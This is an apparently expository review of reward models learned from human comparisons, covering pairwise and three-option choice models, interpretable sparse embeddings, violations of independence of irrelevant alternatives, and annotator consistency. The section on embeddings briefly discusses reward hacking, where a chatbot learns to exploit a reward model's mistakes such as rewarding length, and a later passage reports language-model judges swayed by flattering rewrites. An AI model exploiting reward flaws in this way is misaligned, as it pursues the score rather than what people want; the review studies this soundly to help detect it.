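# Interpretable Reward Models Learned from Human Comparisons of Three Options

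## Reward models and four kinds of question about three options

A reward model is a learned function that gives each output of an AI system a score meant to track how much people prefer it. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and robots to behave in ways that people recognise as good but cannot easily write down as rules. Most reward models learn from comparisons of two outputs and represent what they learn as long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. A separate line of research, mostly in cognitive science, asks people about three items at a time and obtains shorter lists of numbers whose meanings people can name, such as whether an object is food or whether it is metal. Combining the two approaches would give a reward model that lets people inspect the basis for its scores.

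### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so someone has to supply the reward. No one knows how to write the reward for scrambling eggs as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and asking a person to grade every movement would take hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead learned the reward from people's comparisons. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent then trained using the network's predictions as its reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new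 behaviours such as a backflip.

Chatbot developers adopted the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe, in which developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences between the language model's responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

The usual training example consists of a prompt $x$, a response that a person chose and a response that the person rejected. To connect these choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

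$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the examples. The loss on an example is about 0.05 if the model puts the chosen response three points ahead and about 3.05 if it puts it three points behind, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

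Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, because only differences between scores count. The constant could also differ between prompts, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Pairwise data therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt deserves more reward than a good answer to another.

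The formula also makes an assumption about how people choose, which may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however far apart the options' scores are, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when people's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry pattern, training settles on the scores whose predictions come closest to those choices. For example, no set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

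### The embedding and the reward head

It helps to split a reward model into two steps:

$$r(x,y) = g\big(\varphi(x,y)\big)$$

The first step, $\varphi$, turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents them. The second step, the reward head $g$, turns that list into a single score. In the common design that Lambert describes, the embedding is the language model's internal state at the last token of the response, and $g$ is a small linear layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

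Adding up weighted numbers is about as transparent as a calculation can be. The trouble lies in the numbers. A language model's internal state typically has thousands of them, nearly all different from zero and about half of them possibly negative, so a score is the sum of thousands of small contributions that partly cancel. Nor does any single number need to mean anything. Take an invertible matrix $M$, replace $\varphi$ by $M\varphi$ and the weights $w$ by $(M^{-1})^{\top}w$, and every reward stays exactly as it was. The preference data thus give no reason for the third number, say, to stand for politeness rather than for a blend of politeness, length and a hundred other things. (The network's architecture may favour some arrangements over others, but the loss does not.)

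This matters in practice because a reward model can learn to reward the wrong features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on examples whose rejected responses were deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length. The researchers detected this by comparing scores with lengths rather than by examining the model's features, and they describe the features of such models as dense and "black-box". *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) also criticizes conventional reward models as black boxes, and argues that people should be able to check a reward model's reasons before a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

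### Two questions about similarity, two about preference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and something to see there. Reply A names Canberra and one museum in a plain sentence. Reply B also names Canberra, then adds a long, friendly list of sights. Reply C also gives a long, friendly list, but says the capital is Sydney.

In a three-option comparison, one person makes one judgement about a set of three items. There are four kinds of comparison. In the table, $s(A,B)$ is how similar the person finds A and B, and $r(A)$ is how much the person likes A.

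| Kind | Question to the person | Possible answers | Example answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out question | Which reply is least like the other two? | 3 | C | $s(A,B)$ is larger than $s(A,C)$ and $s(B,C)$ |
| Anchor question | Which of B and C is more like A? | 2 | B | $s(A,B)$ is larger than $s(A,C)$ |
| Best-of-three question | Which reply do you prefer? | 3 | B | $r(B)$ is larger than $r(A)$ and $r(C)$ |
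| Three-way ranking | Put the replies in order. | 6 | B, A, C | $r(B)$ is larger than $r(A)$, which is larger than $r(C)$ |

In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to pick the odd one out of three photographs of objects. They note that this is equivalent to picking the most similar pair. The answer doesn't show which of the other two pairs is closer, or why the person chose as they did. Someone who cares about facts will pick C as the odd one out, while someone who looks at the layout will pick A, and neither is mistaken.

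The third item strongly affects which reason people use to pair two items. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk if the remaining item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. A single answer is therefore ambiguous, but many answers about the same item, shown with different items each time, can separate the reasons people find things alike.

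An anchor question yields less information than an odd-one-out question, because every odd-one-out answer implies two anchor answers. If C is the odd one out, then B is closer to A than C is, and A is closer to B than C is. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people which two of three robot movements were most alike, then used each answer twice in training, once with each member of the chosen pair as the anchor. An anchor answer doesn't determine the odd one out, because a person who finds B closer to A than C is may still think that B and C are the closest pair.

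Neither similarity question shows which replies are good, because two replies can resemble each other by sharing a mistake. Preference questions supply that direction. A best-of-three answer leaves the order of the two losers open, and a three-way ranking fills it in. Across many people, though, researchers can work out how common each ranking is without asking anyone to rank. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use the following identity, which holds if people always choose the option they value most:

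$$P(B \succ A \succ C) = P(A \succ C) - P(A \text{ is best of three})$$

If 80 of 100 people prefer A to C and 25 pick A as the best of the three, then the other 55 of those 80 must rank B first, A second and C last.

Neither preference question reveals the reason for a preference. A person may prefer B to A for its warmth, its length or its extra sights. A single ranking also doesn't show whether B is far ahead of A or barely ahead, which we can only tell from how often each answer occurs over many judgements.

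The two families are less distinct than they appear in the table. Some participants in Bobu and colleagues' study said they struggled to trade off different features when judging similarity, and the researchers concluded that similarity questions may not be entirely free of preference.

### What papers mean by "triplet"

Searches for this subject soon turn up the word "triplet", which often means a record with three parts rather than a comparison of three options. Pukdee and colleagues use it for a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and so does *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). The person compared only the two responses. Christiano and colleagues likewise stored their data as "triples" of two clips and the person's answer. In the similarity literature, a triplet is three items that one person judged together.

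Conversely, pairwise data can mislead when it comes from a choice among many options, so the number of outputs the person compared is a better guide than the name of the data format. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) analyses pipelines that pick the best of $N$ responses and pair it with the worst one or a random one. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, people ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into every possible pair, which makes 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. Lambert also describes a loss that keeps the ranking whole, based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to three or more options.

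### Sparse, non-negative embeddings

Each position in an embedding is a dimension, and an item's value there is its loading. An embedding is sparse if most loadings are zero or close to it, and non-negative if none is below zero. Zheng and colleagues chose these constraints so that a loading could express how strongly some aspect of an object is present. *VICE* (2022), which presents a later method of the same type, reports that people could coherently label the dimensions Zheng and colleagues found, with names such as "animate", "tool" or "coarse pattern". The constraints also remove most of the freedom that makes ordinary embeddings unreadable, since applying an arbitrary matrix $M$ would fill in the zeros and make some loadings negative.

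For example, suppose an embedding of the three Canberra replies has two dimensions, correct facts and long list. Let A have loadings (2, 0), B (2, 1) and C (0, 1), and let the reward head weight facts by 1.5 and lists by 0.5. The scores are then 3.0, 3.5 and 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 62% of people prefer B to A and 92% prefer A to C, and the loadings and weights show that facts account for 3 of B's 3.5 points. The head $g$ has to stay simple for this to work. If it were a deep network, we could read the loadings but not explain how they produced the score.

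### Has anyone built the whole thing?

The parts come from different fields. Cognitive scientists contributed the large odd-one-out datasets and the sparse, non-negative embeddings, and they are still refining them. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), for example, uses 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 kinds of object. The theory of choices among several options comes from mathematical psychology and econometrics, and the reward model comes from machine learning.

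Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no published system that learns a reward model end to end from three-option judgements with sparse, non-negative dimensions. Each of the closest systems lacks at least one of these features, though a complete one may exist under another name.

Duan and colleagues built a reward model that people can read. It gives each response a list of sparse, non-negative factors, weights them with another sparse, non-negative list, and trains everything together on text. However, it learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses rather than comparisons of three. Because neither factors nor weights can be negative, no factor can lower a score, so a fault in a response can show up only as the absence of something good.

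Bobu and colleagues work in two stages. They first train an embedding of robot movements on similarity judgements about three options, then fit a reward on top of it to pairwise preferences. They do not constrain the embedding to be sparse or non-negative. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) learns non-negative, readable dimensions from odd-one-out judgements of faces, but it models only similarity. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues learn from best-of-three preferences and prove that these carry information that pairwise preferences lack, though their model has no readable dimensions.

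Other researchers build interpretable reward models without relying on comparisons of three options. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a network to the reward model that represents the model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to condense the reasons people give for their choices into named dimensions.

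In theory, the missing combination looks like a small step. Duan and colleagues' model uses the Bradley–Terry formula only to turn scores into a predicted choice, and a formula for choices among three responses could replace it. Rankings like those used to train InstructGPT already contain the three-way orderings such a model would need.

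## From choices among three options to preference scores

Learning from three-option comparisons requires a formula that extends Bradley–Terry from two responses to three. The usual one is the Plackett–Luce model, which follows from Bradley–Terry and the assumption that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two.

### The Plackett–Luce formula

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of someone choosing response $i$ over response $j$ are $e^{r_i}$ to $e^{r_j}$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores. If a third response doesn't change these odds, the three probabilities must be in the ratio $e^{r_A} : e^{r_B} : e^{r_C}$. They must also add up to one, which gives

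$$P(C \text{ is best of three}) = \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

Suppose A scores 0, B scores 0.8 and C scores 1.8. The exponentials are 1, 2.23 and 6.05, so people choose C with probability 0.65, B with probability 0.24 and A with probability 0.11. Without A, people choose C over B with probability 0.73. The odds of C over B are 2.72 to 1 in both cases, because adding A reduces the probabilities of B and C by the same proportion.

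For a full ranking, the model treats the person as choosing the best of the three and then the better of the two that remain:

$$P(C \succ B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

With the scores above, this is 0.65 × 0.69, or 0.45. The same calculation gives the other five rankings.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.450 |
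| B, C, A | 0.206 |
| C, A, B | 0.202 |
| A, C, B | 0.079 |
| B, A, C | 0.034 |
| A, B, C | 0.029 |

C is above B in three of these rankings, and their probabilities add up to 0.73, which is also the probability that people choose C over B when comparing only those two.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to derive the best-of-three formula. In this derivation, each person's liking for a response is its score plus a random personal amount, and the person picks the response with the highest total. The formula follows if the personal amounts are independent of each other and come from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. Independence is doubtful when responses are similar, because someone unusually fond of one chatty reply will probably like another too.

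### How much one answer can teach

A comparison of two options has two possible answers, so each answer gives at most 1 bit of information. Choosing the best of three options gives at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and ranking all three gives at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

Answers reach these limits only if all possible answers are equally likely beforehand and people answer without randomness. The Plackett–Luce model assumes some randomness in people's answers, which reduces the gain. If three responses have equal scores, one best-of-three answer improves the score estimates as much as 1.33 comparisons of pairs drawn from the three, and one full ranking improves them as much as 2.33.

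People's choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI responses again after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if each choice matched a settled preference 80% of the time. Such a choice carries 0.28 bits of information. A best-of-three choice that names the person's true favourite 80% of the time, with the errors spread evenly, would carry 0.66 bits. But a third response gives people more to compare and more ways to go wrong. If their accuracy fell to about 64%, a best-of-three choice would carry no more information than a choice between two.

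Choosing among three options also takes more effort, because annotators have to read three responses rather than two, and to rank them they must also compare the two losers. If accuracy stayed at 80%, a best-of-three question would be worth asking if it took less than about 2.4 times as long as a pair. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) restricts its analysis to small sets because people can only process so much information at once, and it cites a recommendation of at most seven options. Three is well within that limit, but we can't tell from it how much speed or accuracy people lose in going from two options to three.

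Developers can also get more information from a pair by asking how much better one response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements about chatbot responses, uses six grades of preference, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and has three to five people judge each pair. Each judgement can carry up to 2.58 bits, the same as a ranking of three responses, although people read only two. But the finer grades may be unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" judgements because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent.

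### Fitting scores to rankings

There are two common ways to fit scores to a set of rankings. The first, known as the full likelihood, is to choose the scores that make the complete rankings most probable under Plackett–Luce. For the ranking C, B, A in the example, the loss is $-\log 0.45$, or 0.80. The second is to split each ranking into pairs and apply Bradley–Terry to each pair. The same ranking then becomes three training examples, C over B, C over A and B over A, with losses of 0.31, 0.15 and 0.37.

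Splitting a ranking into pairs works because Plackett–Luce gives each pair the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry, as the 0.73 for C over B illustrates. It wastes some information because it treats the pairs as independent. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are preference cycles, whereas a ranking of three options has only six.

Zhu and colleagues prove results about both methods. They assume that people follow the Plackett–Luce model, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features that are known in advance. With $n$ rankings, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times

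$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of rankings therefore halves the bound. The bound covers error only to the extent that the compared responses differ, so the theorems don't limit the error for a feature that never varies within a set. For the full likelihood, the bound also grows with the square of the number of options, $K$. This makes splitting look better, but Zhu and colleagues think that is only because their proof for the full likelihood is loose.

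Another of their theorems gives the variance of each estimate when there are many rankings, and this variance is lower with the full likelihood. For sets of three, splitting the rankings increases the variance by only about 4% if the responses have equal scores and each score is a separate parameter. In simulations with sets of four and nine options and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had lower error, and the difference was larger with nine options.

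Weights that are accurate on average don't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions where always taking the action with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected reward, however much data there is. This happens because an action that rarely appears in the data can get a high estimate by chance. They address this by lowering the estimates for actions that the data cover poorly.

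Developers use both approaches. Lambert reports that when the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs from their rankings into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted because many pairs shared a prompt. The team instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than one with four. The reward models behind the Starling chatbots used a Plackett–Luce loss on whole rankings. Lambert finds no single best practice among these and other variants.

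### When a third option changes the odds

All of this relies on the formula being right. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that comparisons may not reveal the best behaviour if we don't know how score differences translate into choices, even if there are only two possibilities. For three options, the doubtful part of the formula is its assumption about the odds, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

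Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the guesses "dog", "cat" and "feline" for someone's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the three guesses get equal scores. The formula correctly gives "dog" half of the votes against "cat", but only a third once "feline" is added. But cat lovers would split their votes between "cat" and "feline", and "dog" would keep its half. This is called the similarity effect, in which a new option takes votes mainly from the options it resembles.

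The similarity effect can make a reward model give a higher score to a response that most people like less. Suppose 60% of people like one type of response and 40% like another, and everyone sees two responses of the popular type and one of the less popular type. If the majority splits its votes evenly, each popular response gets 30% and the less popular one gets 40%. Plackett–Luce then scores the less popular response 0.29 higher. If people had compared one response of each type, the popular one would have scored 0.41 higher.

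Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens for sets of any size drawn at random from a language model. For sets of three, their condition simplifies to

$$p < \frac{1+\zeta}{3}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who like the popular type and $\zeta$ is the share of the model's responses that belong to it. The right-hand side is how often people would choose the popular type from a mixed set if all the scores were equal, since that type fills more of the places. If 90% of the responses are of the popular type, the threshold is 63%, and a 60% majority is not enough. A language model that already writes mostly what people want therefore makes the problem worse. With pairs, the threshold is always 50%, so the majority always wins.

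Full rankings would prevent the reversal in this example, because they also record the order of the two responses that weren't chosen. The 60% would put both popular responses above the unpopular one, so each popular response would beat it in 60% of the rankings.

Xu and colleagues also trained a small language model, PaLM 2 XXS, as a reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. It was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more 70% of the time, and it chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model predicted about 70% of the test choices correctly. After training on 800 sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, it predicted fewer than 50% correctly, which is worse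 than guessing. The three GPT-4 answers in each set had split the votes, so each received about 23%, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The researchers deliberately made the sets lopsided and used no human annotators, so the experiment shows that a reward model can fail this way, but not how often it does.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. It found that the better of two similar models wins more often than its overall score implies. This would be expected if similar models share quirks, leaving only a few differences to decide the vote. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Votes between versions of one model were as one-sided as Bradley–Terry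 would predict for a score gap 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes of one generation and 12% for other models from the same company. Voters also declared more ties between related models, and counting every tie reduced the 37% to 21%.

The nested logit, a standard extension of Plackett–Luce, can express this pattern. It groups similar options and divides the score differences within each group by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the pet example, "dog" gets a share of $1/(1+2^{\lambda})$, which is a third when $\lambda = 1$ and approaches a half as $\lambda$ nears zero. The 37% figure corresponds to $\lambda = 0.73$, which would give "dog" 38%.

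Votes on pairs can't show whether that prediction holds for three options, so Bakshi and colleagues also had language models choose among three answers. When they pooled the choices over many prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The shift in log-odds was 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), about enough to turn a 50% chance into 52.5%. Reward models compare responses within a single prompt, and there the shift was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges, so the researchers treat the implication for reward models as a hypothesis.

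### Decoys and compromises

The attraction effect is harder to reconcile with Plackett–Luce. People become more likely to choose an option when a decoy is added that is worse than that option in every respect, but not worse than the other option in every respect. Huber and colleagues tested this in 1982, and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reuses their design. A control group chose between two products that differed in attributes such as price and quality, and another group chose from the same two plus a decoy. Under Plackett–Luce, adding an option can only lower the probability of choosing each of the others. If the decoy raises the share of the product that beats it, no set of scores can fit both groups' choices.

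*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) offers an explanation based on ranks. Suppose reply X is more accurate than reply Y, and Y is warmer than X, so each ranks first once and second once. Then add reply Z, which is less accurate and less warm than X but more accurate than Y. X still ranks first for accuracy and second for warmth, while Y drops from second to third for accuracy. Someone who compares replies by rank will now lean towards X, although neither X nor Y has changed.

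The compromise effect occurs when adding an extreme option makes an existing option more appealing because it is now the middle choice. In an example from *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018), a shopper on a budget prefers a cheap product to a better, more expensive one, but switches to the more expensive one when an even more extreme product is added. An annotator might likewise prefer a short reply to a medium one until a very long reply makes the medium one look moderate.

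*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that, in earlier studies of people, the attraction effect could vanish or reverse depending on where the decoy lay relative to the other options. A decoy worse than both options has little influence. In the paper's own experiments, language models chose between job candidates. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed an attraction effect, and the compromise effect was strong in GPT-4 but weaker in GPT-3.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that an option worse than another in every respect systematically shifted language models' choices between portfolios, by an amount that varied widely between models.

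None of these experiments asked people to choose among AI responses, and it is hard to say when one piece of text is worse than another in every respect. The similarity effect matters more for reward models, since responses from the same language model tend to be alike. Irrelevant features can also sway choices between just two responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a language-model judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored each response separately.

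### Letting the other options count

*DeepHalo* (2026) uses a more flexible choice model, in which the value of an option depends on what accompanies it. For C, shown with A and B, the value is

$$u_C = v_C + v_C(A) + v_C(B) + v_C(A,B)$$

Here $v_C$ is C's own value, $v_C(A)$ and $v_C(B)$ are the separate effects of A and B, and $v_C(A,B)$ is any further effect of having both present. Putting these values into the Plackett–Luce formula in place of fixed scores gives the choice probabilities. If all the context terms are zero, the model reduces to the ordinary Plackett–Luce model.

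The extra terms can reproduce all three effects. In the pet example, if all three words have an own value of 0, and "cat" and "feline" each lower the other's value by 0.69, then "dog" gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. For the attraction effect, suppose two options each have an own value of 0 and split the votes evenly. Adding a decoy with a value of −2 that raises the value of one of them by 0.6 increases that option's share to 62% and reduces its rival's to 34%. The compromise effect works the same way, with an extreme option raising the value of the middle one.

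This flexibility makes the model hard to fit. A set of three options has 12 terms, but the choice frequencies from the three pairs and the full set give only five independent numbers. A reward model would have to learn from many different sets how the text of one response affects the appeal of another. It would also have to score a single response, since a chatbot's user usually sees only one. The own value $v_C$ is the natural candidate for that score, but developers would at least need to show people the same response alongside different alternatives to separate it from the context terms.

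## How consistent and stable human judgements are

The choice models above treat variation in people's answers as random noise around fixed scores. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two responses, a reward model learns a small difference in score. But people can also split for reasons other than noise, and a single score represents some of these poorly.

### Four reasons for a split vote

Suppose 60% of answers favour reply B over reply A. The table gives four simple explanations for this split and shows how often two answers to the same question would match under each.

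| Explanation | What happens | Same person, same day | Same person, weeks later | Two people, same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Everyone leans towards B and picks it 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Change of mind | Everyone preferred A at first and now prefers B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Lasting disagreement | 60% of people always pick B and 40% always pick A | 100% | 100% | 52% |
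| No clear answer | Everyone picks at random, and B is ahead by luck | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Luck is a realistic explanation when there are few annotators, because ten coin flips come out 6 to 4 or more lopsided about three times in four. Real data will usually mix all four causes. Researchers can't separate them using pooled answers, so they have to ask several people the same question and ask the same person more than once. Even then, they can't distinguish weak preferences from no preference, though letting people answer "about the same" may help.

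The remedy for inconsistent judgements depends on their cause. Collecting more answers averages out random error, but it won't settle a lasting disagreement. If people change their minds, developers have to decide which answer to use.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use an example to distinguish lasting disagreement from the lack of a clear answer. Asked for the best season, a chatbot might reply "fall" or "summer", and people will disagree about which reply is better because they like different seasons. If the two replies are "fall" and "autumn", people have nothing to disagree about because both words mean the same season.

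The researchers had three annotators sort 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. The prompt allowed several correct answers in 106 pairs, and the responses were paraphrases of each other in 26. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. Whether the responses were paraphrases made almost no difference. The estimates are three people's guesses, so they are a rough guide to what a population of users wants.

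### The noise ceiling

If people answer the same question differently, no model can predict every answer. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that any model could reach. For a single question, the best a model can do is predict the most common answer, and it will be right as often as people give that answer. The ceiling for a set of questions is therefore the average share of answers that go to the most common choice. If those shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on three questions, the ceiling is

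$$\frac{0.9+0.6+0.5}{3} \approx 0.67$$

A model with an accuracy of 0.65 on these questions would have almost no room for improvement, although it would get more than a third of the answers wrong.

Zheng and colleagues measured the ceiling for their odd-one-out questions about photographs of objects. They collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random questions that they had not used to build their model. After quality control, 614 questions still had at least 20 answers. The ceiling was 67.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Their model predicted 63.7% of the answers correctly, which is 89% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

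This method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because chance partly determines which answer appears most common. If 25 people chose at random among three options, the most popular option would get about 43% of the answers on average rather than 33%. The bias is small for questions with a clear favourite.

Later similarity studies also repeated questions. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* collected 1.25 million odd-one-out choices about 768 videos and repeated some questions 40 times. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* had people answer each of 1,218 anchor questions four times, twice with the two options swapped. Ceilings from different papers aren't always comparable. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, for example, defines the ceiling as the share of variance a model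 could explain, rather than the share of answers it could predict.

Preference datasets for chatbots rarely have 20 answers to a question. But if there are two possible answers, the rate at which pairs of annotators agree is enough to put limits on the ceiling. If two annotators agree with probability $a$, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at its lower limit if people are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest, and at its upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every question. Agreement of 80% implies a ceiling between 80% and 89%.

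All these ceilings apply to models that predict the same answer for everyone. In the case of lasting disagreement above, the ceiling is 60%, but a model given each person's identity could be right every time. Zheng and colleagues' ceiling also reflects differences between people, as well as each person's inconsistency. They say they do not distinguish the two, because they pool answers from many people.

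### How often annotators agree about AI responses

Many published datasets give only one merged label per pair of responses, which hides disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets. In MultiPref, each of about 10,000 response pairs was judged by four annotators. In HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between ratings.

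A pair of responses counts as divided if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators thought one response was significantly better and others thought the other was significantly better. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

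More recent figures vary with the task. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people who compared responses to 300 prompts and could declare a tie. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled pairs without help from language models matched the original human labels between 76% and 81% of the time. This rose to between 84% and 93% when annotators had a language model and relevant earlier examples to help them, though such tools could also make people agree by steering them towards the same answer.

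At the low end, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two annotators agreed only 56% of the time. That puts the noise ceiling between 56% and 67%. The paper itself reports an average majority share of 65%.

A language model in the same study matched the majority's choice 72% of the time. A majority vote averages out individual errors and so is easier to match than one person's choice, which means the 72% alone doesn't show that the model judged better than people. A fairer test leaves out one person and compares both that person and the model with the remaining annotators. The model did at least as well as the person left out in 84% of these comparisons. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that a language model matched the human majority on 81% of pairs of responses in conversations about dementia care, even though the human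 raters often disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues also studied why annotators disagree. They read 100 divided pairs from each dataset, drew up ten possible causes, and then labelled further pairs, allowing several causes per pair. Differences in length contributed to disagreement in 38% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32% respectively, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects people's tastes rather than annotator mistakes.

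The causes they found are plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred them from the responses and did not ask the same annotators again. For example, when two responses differ in length, the annotators may have disagreed because one annotator was careless, not because of the length. To rule that out, researchers need to know whether people would give the same answers if asked again.

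### Asking the same person again

The ten people who repeated their comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* after three days were more consistent when their first opinion was strong. They favoured the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%). With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance. The 59% also understates their consistency, because a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

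Larger studies have looked at moral choices rather than AI responses. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had spent waiting. In the larger of two experiments, people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

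Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that matched that person's more common choice. For three easy questions, on which nearly everyone agreed, stability was at least 99%. For three controversial questions, it was between 86% and 88%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the analysis gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

The stability figures measure how often a person gives their usual answer, which is partly why they look higher than the 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers will match about 76% of the time. Someone who answered 20 repeats by flipping a coin would have an average stability of 59%, since one side usually comes up more often than the other.

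On controversial questions, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (11 to 14 seconds) than when they kept to it (9 to 10 seconds), so haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people's answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores. This is consistent with the random noise that the model assumes.

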